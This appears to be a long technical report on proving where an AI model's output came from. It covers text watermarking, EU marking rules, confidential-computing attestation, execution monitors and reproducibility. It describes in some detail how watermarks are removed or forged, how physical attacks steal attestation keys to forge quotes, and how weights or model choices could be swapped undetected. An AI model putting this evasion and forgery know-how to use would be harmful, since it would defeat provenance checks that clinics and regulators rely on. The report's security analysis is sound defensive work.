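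Google's SynthID-Text watermarks text by choosing each token through a tournament. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and computes pseudorandom scores for each from a secret key and the preceding tokens. It then compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the higher-scoring one in each round, and uses the overall winner as the next token. To detect the watermark, someone with the key averages the scores over the whole text, which should give about 0.5 for unmarked text and a higher value for marked text.

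Both methods need a reasonable amount of text. If the clinic's code is three tokens long, all three would be preferred by chance one time in eight, so the count would be almost useless as evidence. A page of explanation would give the detector many more tokens to count. The settings s should also include the watermark, because re-running the model without the same key may produce different tokens.

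*SynthID-Image* (2025), which covers Google's watermark for images, distinguishes two aims an attacker might have. Removal makes the detector miss marked content, and forgery makes it accept content the provider's system never marked.

The evidence on removing watermarks from text is mixed. In *Vaporizer* (2026), the most successful attack on SynthID-Text was a paraphrasing program, which worked on 14 per cent of samples. This figure probably overstates the watermark's strength, because an attack counted as successful only if the average score fell below 0.5, and text with no watermark would meet that test only about half the time. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) describes a study by Diaa and colleagues in which specially trained paraphrasers evaded every watermark tested, with negligible loss of quality and without using the detector.

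Forgery matters more to a claim about origin, because it can make a provider appear responsible for words its model never produced. According to *MarkSec* (2026), a forger usually has to recover part of the watermark's pattern first and can then favour the same tokens when generating new text. *DITTO* (2025) transfers the pattern by training another model on watermarked outputs, and reports that this attack was highly effective against SynthID-Text.

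Combining the two kinds of mark still leaves gaps. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) warns that someone can remove the C2PA credential and then alter the text. Suppose the model writes a long explanation containing the words "no sign of pneumonia", and somebody removes the credential and deletes the "no". The credential that would have exposed the edit is gone, but the watermark is spread over hundreds of other tokens, so the detector will still attribute the altered explanation to the provider.

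A watermark therefore gives the clinic very few of the items on its list. If the detector finds a watermark and nobody forged it, much of the text came from a system that used a particular key. The clinic learns nothing about the context or the seed, and it learns the model and the date only if the provider uses different keys for different models and dates.

### What Article 50 requires

The European Union now requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. This duty is set out in paragraph 2 of the consolidated law on the European Commission's *Article 50* page. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty does not cover systems that help with standard editing, systems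 that do not substantially alter what the user supplied, or some law-enforcement uses.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, extends the deadline for marking outputs to 2 December 2026 for providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August. It did not change the wording of the marking duty. Other parts of Article 50 require providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and require organisations that use such systems to disclose deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest.

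The clinic's diagnosis code probably needs no mark, because the European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, excludes short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters. A written explanation for the doctor could need one, unless it falls under a narrow exemption for business-to-business uses. National authorities will handle most enforcement, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

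The law does not name a technique, and according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, the Commission has not identified any single method that meets the standard by itself. A voluntary code of practice offers providers one way to comply. For most content that can circulate online, it calls for both signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*. It also lets providers limit access to text-watermark detectors to verified experts, to compensate for the lower reliability of text watermarks.

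The mark has to show only that an AI system generated or manipulated the content, and the doctor in this example already knows that. A provider can therefore satisfy the marking duty without disclosing which weights, prompt or settings it used.

### What a complete record leaves open

Even if the provider supplies every field on the list and proves that the reply came only from the model's run, the code may still be wrong, and the patient may have bronchitis. A model that is 94 per cent accurate gives the wrong code for about six notes in every hundred, and the record of each mistake can be complete and genuine. *AEX* therefore does not claim that an attested output is true.

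The sources in the context may also be wrong or dishonest. A hash can establish exactly which guideline the model read, but not whether its publisher was competent or had been paid to favour a particular treatment. A laboratory could sign a blood count taken from the wrong patient. The clinic would still have to decide which publishers and laboratories to trust. If it later found a guideline misleading, a complete record would let it identify the other patients whose codes the model had produced after reading that guideline.

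## Can trusted hardware sign for a single response?

A provider could run its model inside a protected machine and have the hardware sign a statement about each reply. Chantasantitam and colleagues built such a system, PAL\*M, from a server with Intel's TDX and an Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU), both commercially available. Like Laminator's inference card, the signed statement ties the pneumonia code to the patient's note and to a hash of the model.

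Laminator keeps the whole computation inside an SGX enclave, which would be far too slow for a large language model. PAL\*M protects a whole virtual machine and its GPU.

### From the note to the signature

In PAL\*M, the "initiator" sends the request and may be a different party from the verifier. The clinic could check the evidence immediately or pass it to a regulator to check months later.

Before any request arrives, the provider's server starts the protected virtual machine, and the TDX hardware hashes its software. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on encryption keys. A signed reply then takes eight steps:

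1. The clinic sends the operation it wants (here, inference), a challenge such as a nonce, and the patient's note. It can ask for a model that the provider already holds.
2. The provider's ordinary software, which the clinic does not trust, saves the request to disk.
3. The virtual machine reads the note and the model into its protected memory and hashes them there.
4. It runs the model, using the GPU for the heavy arithmetic, and hashes the reply.
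5. It puts the operation, the challenge and the hashes into the part of the TDX report that software may fill.
6. The processor adds the launch measurement and computes a message authentication code over the report. Such a code resembles a signature, except that the same secret key creates it and checks it.
7. Intel's signing program checks the code and signs the report, producing a quote.
8. The clinic receives the reply and the quote. It checks the signature, the challenge and the measurements of the virtual machine, the TDX firmware and the GPU, then compares the remaining hashes with its own note, the reply it received and the model it expected.

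The provider could alter the note while it is on disk, but the virtual machine hashes what it loaded, so the hash would not match the clinic's copy. The report also passes through the provider's software between steps 6 and 7. If that software changed the report, the authentication code would no longer match.

Chantasantitam and colleagues describe step 5 as joining the items end to end. But the field holds only 64 bytes, which two of their SHA-256 hashes would fill. A working version would presumably hash the joined list and send the list with the quote.

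The GPU needs its own attestation, because the provider could attach an ordinary GPU that offers no protection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces how this works on an H100. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign a report. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements in the report with reference values from another Nvidia service. PAL\*M includes the GPU's evidence with its own, so the clinic would notice if that evidence were missing.

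PAL\*M can also produce the accuracy score itself. If the test notes don't fit in protected memory, the virtual machine has to read them from the provider's disk as it needs them, and the provider could change a note between one read and the next. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it reads it. An ordinary running hash would depend on the order of the records, which is a problem because training programs often read them in random order. PAL\*M instead turns each record d, joined to its position in the dataset, into a number and multiplies these numbers modulo a large prime:

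dataset hash = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n).

The product is the same whatever order the program reads the records in, but it changes if the provider replaces a record or swaps two of them. The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. On a standard multiple-choice test of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, the method raised PAL\*M's share of the running time from 2.5 to 11.2 per cent.

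### What the signature covers

PAL\*M defines a single inference as

r = M(tok(q)),

where q is the query, tok the tokenizer, M the model and r the reply. The evidence contains a hash of each of the four, plus the GPU's report. In a chat session, the model also receives the earlier turns of the conversation, H′, so the definition becomes

r = M(tok(H′ ‖ q)).

Here the evidence also includes a hash of the whole conversation. If the provider's software had left another patient's note in the conversation, the hash would not match the clinic's own record.

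*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes this kind of assurance as a certificate that an output came from running a given program on a given input. But as with Laminator's scripts, someone still has to read the program first, because it could add a secret instruction to every note and report the hash of the note alone, and the quote would still verify.

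The table compares PAL\*M's definitions with the list of things that could have put a different code on the doctor's screen.

| Item | Single inference | Chat session |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and tokenizer | Hash of each | Hash of each |
| The clinic's note | Hash | Hash |
| Earlier turns | No entry | Hash |
| Hidden instructions and retrieved documents | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Decoding rule, steering and filters | No entry | No entry |
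| Seed | No entry | No entry |
| Serving code | Launch measurement | Launch measurement |
| Reply | Hash | Hash |
| Time | Challenge only | Challenge only |
| Later edits | No entry | No entry |

The clinic could detect a later edit by hashing the text on the screen, if that text is supposed to match the model's reply exactly. The missing settings and seed are a more serious problem. If the program chooses at random between pneumonia and bronchitis, M(tok(q)) has no single value, and a quote for either code would be valid.

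The launch measurement may partly make up for this. If the decoding rule is written into the virtual machine's software, the measurement covers it, and a reader of the code can find it. If the program takes its settings from a separate file or from the provider's request, the clinic learns nothing about them. The gap would be easy to close. PAL\*M's definition for training already includes a hash of the training settings, a provider can add measurements by writing another script, and two more short hashes would take almost no time to compute.

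Without a fixed seed, the provider could also rerun the model on the note until it produced the code the provider preferred. To prevent this, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the verifier publish nonces that expire, and perhaps accept only evidence from chat sessions, where earlier attempts would appear in the history.

This would help only if the provider could not start again. The provider controls the server, so it could start five virtual machines from the same software and give each one the same note and nonce. Each history would then show only one attempt. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a separate attestation service issues a signing key to each registered virtual machine, which they say guarantees that only one copy exists. Deriving the seed from the clinic's nonce would be simpler, as long as every copy computes the same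 probabilities.

PAL\*M also uses plain hashes instead of commitments, so its evidence can reveal a diagnosis code. The initiator may publish that evidence in a public log, an option Chantasantitam and colleagues mention. They used Tamarin, a tool for checking security protocols, to prove that private outputs stay secret. But Tamarin's model assumes that a hash can't be reversed, which is reasonable for a long reply but not for a three-token code.

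The same analysis found that someone who controls the server and the network cannot forge a quote, replay an old one or change the inputs unnoticed. This result depends on the processor and the GPU working as intended and keeping their keys secret. The analysis represents inference as a function with one output for each input, so it could not have revealed that the seed was missing.

### What one signed reply costs

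Chantasantitam and colleagues timed PAL\*M on Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights take up 15 gigabytes. One prompt took 14.54 seconds without PAL\*M's measurements and 43.31 seconds with them. A session of 50 prompts took 227.02 seconds without them and 256.19 seconds with them. The added time was therefore

43.31 − 14.54 = 28.77 seconds for one prompt, and

256.19 − 227.02 = 29.17 seconds for fifty.

The two figures are close because PAL\*M spends most of the added time hashing the model, which it does only once per session. For the single prompt, hashing took 27.17 seconds, while producing the Intel and Nvidia evidence took 0.75 seconds. The 49 extra prompts added only about one second of hashing.

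The researchers report an overhead of 66 per cent for the single prompt, but they calculate it as a share of the total time. Compared with the time without PAL\*M, the increase is 28.77 / 14.54, or about 198 per cent, so the prompt took almost three times as long. For the session, the added time is 11 per cent of the total and 13 per cent of the time without PAL\*M.

For smaller models, too, the extra time depends mainly on the size of the weights. Google's Gemma-3-4B, at 8 gigabytes, needed about 18.5 extra seconds whether it was given one prompt or fifty. Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini, at just over 7 gigabytes, needed about 16.6 extra seconds.

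If a clinic's provider hashed the weights only at start-up, the delay would be 29 seconds each morning, which a clinic that sends notes all day would hardly notice. Each reply would then take a few hundredths of a second to hash, plus the time to sign.

The session spent 0.92 seconds on attestation, which suggests that PAL\*M produced one quote for all 50 replies. If the clinic needed a quote before acting on each code, the 50 quotes would take about 46 seconds and make the session about a third longer than it would be without PAL\*M. The provider could avoid most of this delay by having the hardware attest a signing key once and using that key to sign each reply, as Laminator does.

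All these times come from a server that was already running in confidential mode, so they leave out any slowdown from the protection itself.

### How much the protection slows the model

Asad and Grunseid measured that slowdown on B200 GPUs, part of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. They ran each model on the same server with and without confidential mode. The table lists the reductions in throughput, the number of tokens the server produces per second.

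| Model | Workload | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 GPU, standard SGLang serving software | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 GPU, modified software, 256-token replies | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 GPUs, 2,048-token replies | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 GPUs, 2,048-token replies | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 GPUs, 256-token replies | 14.4% |

The loss with the standard software comes mostly from GPU idle time rather than encryption. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token while it sends the last one back to the processor. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for that transfer to finish first. Asad and Grunseid moved the transfer to a separate thread, and the loss almost disappeared, although one combination of long prompts and long replies was still 6.5 per cent worse.

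Each command to the GPU also takes longer, because it passes through an encrypted channel. The time rose from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, an increase of about 12. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, needed about 185 commands for each round of token generation, so the expected delay is

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

Protection added a measured 2.28 milliseconds to a round that took 4.51 milliseconds without it. Software can avoid most of this delay by grouping many commands into one.

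With several GPUs, the traffic between them needs encryption too. Much of the delay this adds comes while the model reads the prompt, so it slows short replies the most. The clinic sends whole notes and gets back a code of a few tokens, so its slowdown would probably be closer to the 14 per cent in the last row than to the 1 to 3 per cent that Asad and Grunseid emphasise. However, that row comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by about two percentage points.

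Schambach and colleagues found larger overheads on an H200, a GPU from Nvidia's previous generation. Running Llama-3.1-8B with prompts and replies of 128 tokens, they measured a throughput overhead of 62.8 per cent when the GPU handled one request at a time and 35.0 per cent when it handled 64. They used different serving software as well as an older GPU, so the two studies don't show how much Blackwell itself reduced the overhead.

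They also timed the attestation of the processor and GPU together, which took 1.16 seconds on average. It would probably take longer in a real deployment. Their server was a pre-production model whose quotes Intel's library could not verify, so they skipped that check, along with any GPU measurements that their software did not recognise. They also ran the verifier on the same server to avoid network delays.

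### What the clinic has to trust

Every check the clinic makes relies on keys and reference values from Intel and Nvidia. If either company lost control of its root key, an attacker could create convincing evidence for hardware that does not exist.

The clinic also has to trust firmware it cannot inspect. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, found that most of the H100's confidential-computing software was closed, so they had to work out its design from patents, open-source drivers and the messages between components. They could not establish which of two processors inside the GPU produces the attestation report, because Nvidia identified one in a talk and the other in its patents.

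Confidential mode is supposed to stop the server from reading the GPU's control registers, which hold settings and status information. Gu and colleagues tested this by trying to read the whole register space, and 1,042 locations, or about 0.02 per cent, still returned values. They could not tell whether these were harmless, because Nvidia does not document most of the registers, so they asked the company to explain them.

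They also examined how data travels between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. The contents of commands were encrypted, but some of the information used to manage the command queue was not. An attacker who controls the server could watch the queue's activity and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The code for one important route, which Nvidia's CUDA software uses to run programs on the GPU, was closed, so the researchers could only guess how that route was protected.

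The possible interference with commands matters more than the leaked information for a claim about an output's origin, because a dropped or repeated command could change the result. Gu and colleagues describe this as a partial loss of integrity and do not claim to have changed a model's answer. They tested one H100 at a time, with AMD processors, so newer GPUs may behave differently. They reported their findings to Nvidia's security team, but the paper's main text does not include a reply.

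Someone may also have legitimate access to the virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing cloud software, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and act as its most powerful user without changing the launch measurement. Their system withholds secret keys until it has attested the application, which makes it harder for such an administrator to read the data. A clinic using PAL\*M would need to confirm that the measured software does not allow these logins.

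Attackers with physical access to the server are harder to defend against. Schambach and colleagues assume an attacker who can probe the server's memory, but PAL\*M's threat model excludes attacks on the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory.

In 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed with an attack called TEE.fail that the exclusion was necessary. TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a protected machine's memory, on the assumption that someone watching the memory bus will learn nothing useful. The researchers recovered secret keys from servers with current DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. These included attestation signing keys from fully updated Intel servers, which let the researchers forge TDX quotes that passed verification.

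They also used the stolen Intel keys to defeat the protection that Nvidia's confidential GPUs are meant to provide. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU is exposed to such attacks because it depends on the protected virtual machine, which holds the data before the GPU receives it and has full control over the GPU's configuration.

Intel and AMD both replied that physical attacks of this kind fall outside their products' threat models, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix. The clinic is therefore exposed if the provider owns the server. With a stolen key, the provider could sign a quote containing the hash of the 91 per cent model, the clinic's note and any diagnosis code, without running the model. The quote would pass the clinic's checks, and Intel could revoke the key only if it learned of the theft.

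The clinic would be safer if the provider rented its servers from a cloud company with good physical security, since the provider would then need an accomplice or a break-in to reach the memory. An ordinary TDX quote does not show which building the server is in, so the cloud company would have to confirm separately that the machine was one of its own.

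## Can the evidence show which code wrote the output?

Suppose the provider's protected machine holds both the 94 per cent accurate model and the cheaper 80 per cent accurate one, and the clinic asks for the better one. The launch measurement covers both models and the program that chooses between them, so it is the same whichever model answers. PAL\*M adds hashes of the model, the note and the reply, but software inside the protected machine computes those hashes. An attacker who takes over that software with a malicious note could hash the better model's file and return the cheaper model's answer, and the processor would sign the report as usual.

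Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that such attacks are realistic. They cite recently disclosed vulnerabilities in PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used machine-learning libraries, and research in which attackers influenced the choice between models without changing any model or code.

Security researchers had already developed two kinds of evidence about running programs, mostly for small devices. Control-flow attestation reports the path a program took through its code. Proof of execution shows that a named operation ran and that nothing else wrote its output.

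### The path a program took

A program consists of short blocks of instructions, and the jump, call or return at the end of each block determines which block runs next. A control-flow graph shows every permitted transition between blocks. A code-reuse attack typically forces a transition that is not in the graph, for instance by overwriting a function's return address.

The first system to attest control flow was C-FLAT (2016), according to Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes in their *SoK* on run-time integrity. (The letters stand for "systematization of knowledge", and the review of cloud machines mentioned earlier is a separate paper.) C-FLAT's designers modified the program so that it calls a routine in TrustZone, a protected area of Arm processors, before each move. The routine adds the destination to a hash chain and lets the program continue. In *On the Verification of Control Flow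 Attestation Evidence* (2024), Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes give an example with moves to the addresses e004, f000, e008 and a100:

H₀ = H(e004 ⊕ 0)

H₁ = H(f000 ⊕ H₀)

H₂ = H(e008 ⊕ H₁)

final value = H(a100 ⊕ H₂).

Here H is a hash function and ⊕ combines two values. The device signs the final value together with the verifier's nonce.

To check the value, the verifier has to work out which legal path would produce it. A program with 20 two-way branches in a row has 2²⁰ (about a million) paths, and each additional branch doubles the number. If no legal path matches, the verifier knows that something went wrong but can't tell what the program did instead. Later systems therefore send the whole list of destinations. They save space by recording a simple loop once with a count, or by using a single bit for a branch whose two destinations are known in advance. With the full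 list, the verifier can find the exact call or return that the attacker corrupted.

Even a full list may not help the clinic, because an attacker who overwrites the diagnosis code for pneumonia with the one for bronchitis in memory need not change the path. Some schemes also record the program's data inputs, which can expose this kind of change, according to *SoK*. The path also may not show whose weights the program used, because two neural networks with the same layers will take much the same path through the same library.

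Recording every move also slows the program, and an attacker who controls the program may be able to tamper with the recording. *HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026) leaves the program unmodified and relies on the processor's performance counters, which count events such as executed instructions. It uses Keystone, an open-source TEE for RISC-V processors. Trusted software reads the counters whenever the program hands over control, and a second enclave checks whether any legal path could have produced those counts. The program cannot send data out of its enclave until it passes the check.

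Suppose the direct route between two readings takes 100 instructions and 4 branches, and each pass through a loop adds 10 instructions and 1 branch. A reading of 150 instructions and 9 branches fits five passes, but the second enclave would reject 153 instructions and 9 branches because no legal path produces those counts. If the program has many loops, though, almost any reading will fit some combination of them.

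Pott and colleagues tested this by altering recorded runs, such as by removing or replacing one block. Using the board's three counters, they caught 92 to 96 per cent of the altered segments in a "Hello, World!" program. In a small cryptography program, the detection rate was practically zero when they weighted each segment by its number of instructions, because most instructions ran in a few long segments full of loops. Simulating 17 counters and adding 49 measurement points made detection nearly perfect for that program, but it then took 11.7 seconds to run instead of 0.81, and checking the readings took another 23 minutes. They think the method could work on Intel TDX, but only Intel can make the necessary changes to TDX's trusted software.

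### Proof that an operation ran

Proof of execution comes closer to what the clinic wants to know. The prover must show that the operation is installed, that it ran when the verifier requested it, and that only this run modified the reported output. An early version, Flicker (2008), combined a Trusted Platform Module with a processor feature that starts a small program in isolation from the rest of the system. APEX (2020) brought the idea to microcontrollers, the simple processors in sensors and appliances. It adds hardware that invalidates the proof if anything tampers with the program, its output or the monitoring records.

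Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and names a function, such as one that reads a temperature sensor.
2. A trusted component on the device suspends all other programs and starts the function.
3. The function runs without interruption and produces its output.
4. The trusted component signs the function's code, the output and the nonce together.

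If another program tries to interrupt or interfere, the component produces no proof. This is a problem for devices that must meet deadlines, since an urgent task may need to run before the function finishes. Joia Neto and colleagues therefore designed PEARTS, which allows interruptions but monitors for interference during them. Their devices have a single processor core and a few dozen kilobytes of memory.

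Chantasantitam and colleagues explain why these designs do not work on a cloud server. The microcontroller versions rely on hardware that monitors one operation's output, and cloud processors have nothing equivalent. A confidential virtual machine protects its contents from the host, but everything inside it shares the same memory, so the provider would need a separate virtual machine for each model. Records kept by the operating system inside the machine would be unreliable if an attacker had taken over that system. Intel and AMD offer ways to divide a virtual machine into compartments, but these differ between manufacturers and don't record which operation wrote a particular output.

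Machine learning adds another difficulty, because several models often share one library, and code in that library may legitimately write the output for any of them.

### One request and two loaded models

EVOLVE, the system that Chantasantitam and colleagues propose, solves these problems in software. The provider builds its program with a modified compiler, which replaces almost every write to memory with a call to a small program called the "monitor". The exceptions are writes to a function's own temporary variables, which are kept in an area of memory called the stack.

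The compiler also sends indirect calls through the monitor. In an indirect call, the program reads the next function's address from memory, so an attacker who overwrites that address can choose what code runs next. The monitor is part of the virtual firmware, the software that starts the protected machine. The input, the output, each model and the shared library have separate address ranges.

When the machine starts, the TDX hardware measures the firmware and the monitor, and the firmware measures the prepared program. Call the better model A and the cheaper one B. A request for model A then takes five steps:

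1. The clinic sends its note, a nonce and its choice of model.
2. The monitor stores the note and the choice in the input range. It authorises model A to write the output, assigns the shared library to A and starts the model.
3. At each monitored write, the monitor checks the destination and the location of the code that requested the write. It blocks writes to the input, to itself or to its records. Only model A and the library assigned to it may write the output.
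4. At each indirect call, the monitor checks the destination. It blocks calls into its own internal functions and records any call into model B as a violation.
5. When model A finishes, the monitor releases the library and requests a TDX report containing the input, the output, the nonce and four flags. Intel's signing program signs it.

Each flag must equal 1 for the clinic to accept the reply.

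| Flag | Meaning of 1 |
|---|---|
| Begin | The request was valid and the monitor started the model |
| Finish | The model returned |
| Memory writes | No monitored write broke the rules |
| Indirect calls | No indirect call broke the rules |

The clinic also compares the input in the report with what it sent. If the provider's host had changed "A" to "B" on the way in, the two would differ. As with PAL\*M, a patient's note would be too long for the report, so a version for the clinic would need to use hashes.

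Suppose an attacker changes an address in memory so that the program calls model B when it should be running model A. The monitor allows the call but sets the indirect-calls flag to 0. Model B may still produce a diagnosis code, but the clinic will reject it.

If B's own code writes the output, the memory-writes flag also falls to 0. (The monitor blocks this write in the paper's main text but allows it in the appendix. The clinic would reject the reply either way.) If B writes the output through the shared library, the monitor attributes the write to A, because the library is still assigned to A. The clinic would then have only the indirect-calls flag to reveal the swap.

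### What the proofs cover

Chantasantitam and colleagues wrote the monitor's basic checks in F\*, a language that lets programmers prove that a function meets its specification. They proved that the function for checking whether an address a lies in a given range returns "yes" exactly when start ≤ a < end. They also proved that only a flag value of exactly 1 counts as a pass, and that putting the flags into the report cannot turn a failure into a pass. The F\* tools then translated these functions into C.

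The proofs do not cover the rest of the monitor, which the researchers wrote in Rust. This part reads the address ranges, stores the flags, passes addresses to the verified functions and acts on the results. If it passed the wrong address, the verified function would still work correctly, but the right address would go unchecked. The proofs also do not cover the modified compiler, and they assume that the F\* tools and the ordinary C compiler work properly.

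The exception for temporary variables may be a weak point. Chantasantitam and colleagues consider it safe because the stack is separate from the ranges that the monitor protects. But a program that uses an out-of-bounds index into a stack array can write to memory far outside that array. If the compiler exempts array elements too, such a write could reach the output without passing through the monitor.

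### What the monitoring costs

The researchers tested EVOLVE on 20 models trained on five public datasets. Half were groups of decision trees of up to 29 megabytes, and half were small neural networks of up to 8.35 megabytes. Compared with the same models on TDX without EVOLVE, requests took 1.07 times as long on average for the trees and 2.13 times as long for the networks. The increase was less than 2 milliseconds for every model.

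These times include about 0.02 milliseconds for what the researchers call quote generation. That probably covers only the processor's report and not Intel's signature, since PAL\*M took 0.75 seconds to produce its Intel and Nvidia evidence. The slowdown in the model's own running time reached 6.95 times for one of the networks.

The networks differ so much because each monitored write costs about 0.5 microseconds, however much arithmetic comes before it. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and writes down the total. The published times suggest roughly 8 nanoseconds per multiplication and three monitored writes per neuron. On these estimates, a neuron with 30 inputs goes from 0.24 to

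0.24 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.74 microseconds,

which is about 7 times as long. A neuron with 617 inputs goes from 4.9 to 6.4 microseconds, or 1.3 times as long. Those ratios are close to the measured slowdowns for the larger networks on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 inputs and a speech dataset with 617. Decision trees mostly read and compare values, so they trigger few writes.

More efficient arithmetic would make the relative slowdown worse, because each write would still take the same amount of time. Indirect calls would also be slower for a provider with many models, since checking each call took 0.82 microseconds with two models loaded and 2.93 microseconds with ten.

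Chantasantitam and colleagues describe the end-to-end overhead as negligible because a complete run took less than 1 per cent longer. But starting the machine and loading the program took 2.5 of the about 3 seconds in a complete run. The clinic's provider would start its server once and then answer many requests, so the per-request figures are more relevant.

### Would a change to the weights be flagged?

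Chantasantitam and colleagues list the corruption of weights after measurement among the attacks that existing systems miss. Going by EVOLVE's published rules, its monitor would miss this attack too. The rules protect the input, the output, the monitor and its flags. If the program writes to the weights, the monitor allows the write because the destination is outside those ranges.

An attacker could therefore submit a note that exploits a bug and alters model A's weights to favour bronchitis. When the clinic sends the next patient's note, model A itself runs, reads the altered weights and writes the code for bronchitis. All four flags equal 1, and the launch measurement is unchanged.

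The attacker might not need to alter any weights. The shared library for neural networks receives each model's weights as data when the model runs. If the attacker can change where the library reads them from, the library could compute the answer with model B's weights while still counting as part of model A. The program would never call model B's code, so no flag would change.

The provider could prevent direct changes by keeping the weights in read-only memory, but Chantasantitam and colleagues assume this protection only for code. Another option is to add the weights to the monitor's list of protected ranges, which should be fairly simple because the monitor already compares every destination with that list. Neither change would stop the attacker from redirecting the library to the other model's weights, so the provider would also have to protect the recorded location of the correct weights.

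A bug in the shared library could also corrupt the output itself. If the bug lets an overlong note overwrite the finished diagnosis code, the monitor allows the write because the library is authorised to write to the output. The flags therefore show that no code outside model A and its library wrote the output through a monitored write, but the authorised code may have written the wrong value.

### When the model runs on a graphics processor

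The clinic's language model needs a GPU, and EVOLVE cannot monitor what a GPU writes. The Nvidia drivers that connect the GPU securely also require an operating-system kernel, the core program that manages memory and devices. EVOLVE's programs run directly on the firmware, without a kernel. A kernel can change which parts of memory a program's addresses refer to, so fixed address ranges would no longer be enough to keep two models apart. Sending all the kernel's own writes through the monitor would be slow. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

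In *WarpGuard* (2026), Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, extended control-flow attestation to programs that use a CPU and a GPU together. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so logging each thread's path separately would produce an enormous number of records. But the GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the active threads in a warp all execute the same instruction, so WarpGuard makes one record per warp. If threads in a warp take different branches, each subgroup makes its own record.

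WarpGuard also records each time the processor starts a program on the GPU. The record contains a hash of the GPU program, the number of threads, and the place in the main program that started it. Without this record, an attacker could run a legitimate GPU program in the wrong place undetected. In an example from Lindenmeier and colleagues, an attacker replaces a robot's obstacle detector with another approved model that usually reports no obstacle. The paths on the processor and the GPU would each look normal, but the verifier would detect that this GPU program was not permitted at that point.

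To test WarpGuard, the researchers reproduced an attack by Guo and colleagues, in which a program writes past the end of an array on the GPU and overwrites a return address. The program then jumped to a function that added 10 to a value instead of 1. Both functions were part of the approved program, but the jump between them was not on the control-flow map, and WarpGuard detected it. The researchers did not run the model-substitution attack but argued from the design that WarpGuard would catch it. In their prototype, someone has to check by hand that the GPU programs that started were permitted, and nothing checks the processor's path. The prototype identifies GPU programs with FNV-1a, a fast hash not designed to stop attackers from finding two programs with the same hash.

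In tests of eight image-processing networks on a small Nvidia computer designed for devices such as robots, recording every block made the networks 15.5 to 120 times slower. Recording only the start of each function made them 1.9 to 6.9 times slower, but it gives the verifier less detail about the path.

WarpGuard assumes that the operating system and GPU drivers are trustworthy. That may be reasonable for a robot owner worried about outside attackers, but the clinic's provider controls that software. The GPU also stores its records in memory that a compromised GPU program might overwrite before the processor collects them. The hash covers the GPU program's instructions but not the weights it reads. If models A and B differed only in their weights, they might start the same GPU programs, in which case WarpGuard's records would not show which model had answered.

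## Can a verifier check a response by running the model again?

A verifier could repeat the provider's computation instead of monitoring its machine. Anyone who has the weights, context, settings and seed behind the pneumonia code can run the model and check whether it produces the same code. This needs no signature from Intel or Nvidia. However, two runs of a language model often give different answers even when nobody has tampered with either.

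### Why honest runs differ

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A language model adds up thousands of numbers to compute each logit. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR* that the order of these additions depends on the type of GPU, on the low-level programs ("kernels") that do the arithmetic, and on how many requests the server is processing together. That number changes from moment to moment. Some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and in these models other customers' requests can affect which sub-networks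 process the clinic's note.

The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two codes that are almost tied, just as rounding the weights can. Each token the model generates also depends on the tokens before it, so one changed word near the start of an explanation can change everything after it.

Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which ran the same prompt 1,000 times through a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most probable token and so had no deliberate randomness. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared local copies of two smaller models with commercial services offering the same models, and found no exact matches across 100 prompts. A verifier that required identical text would therefore accuse honest providers.

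### Fixing the order of operations

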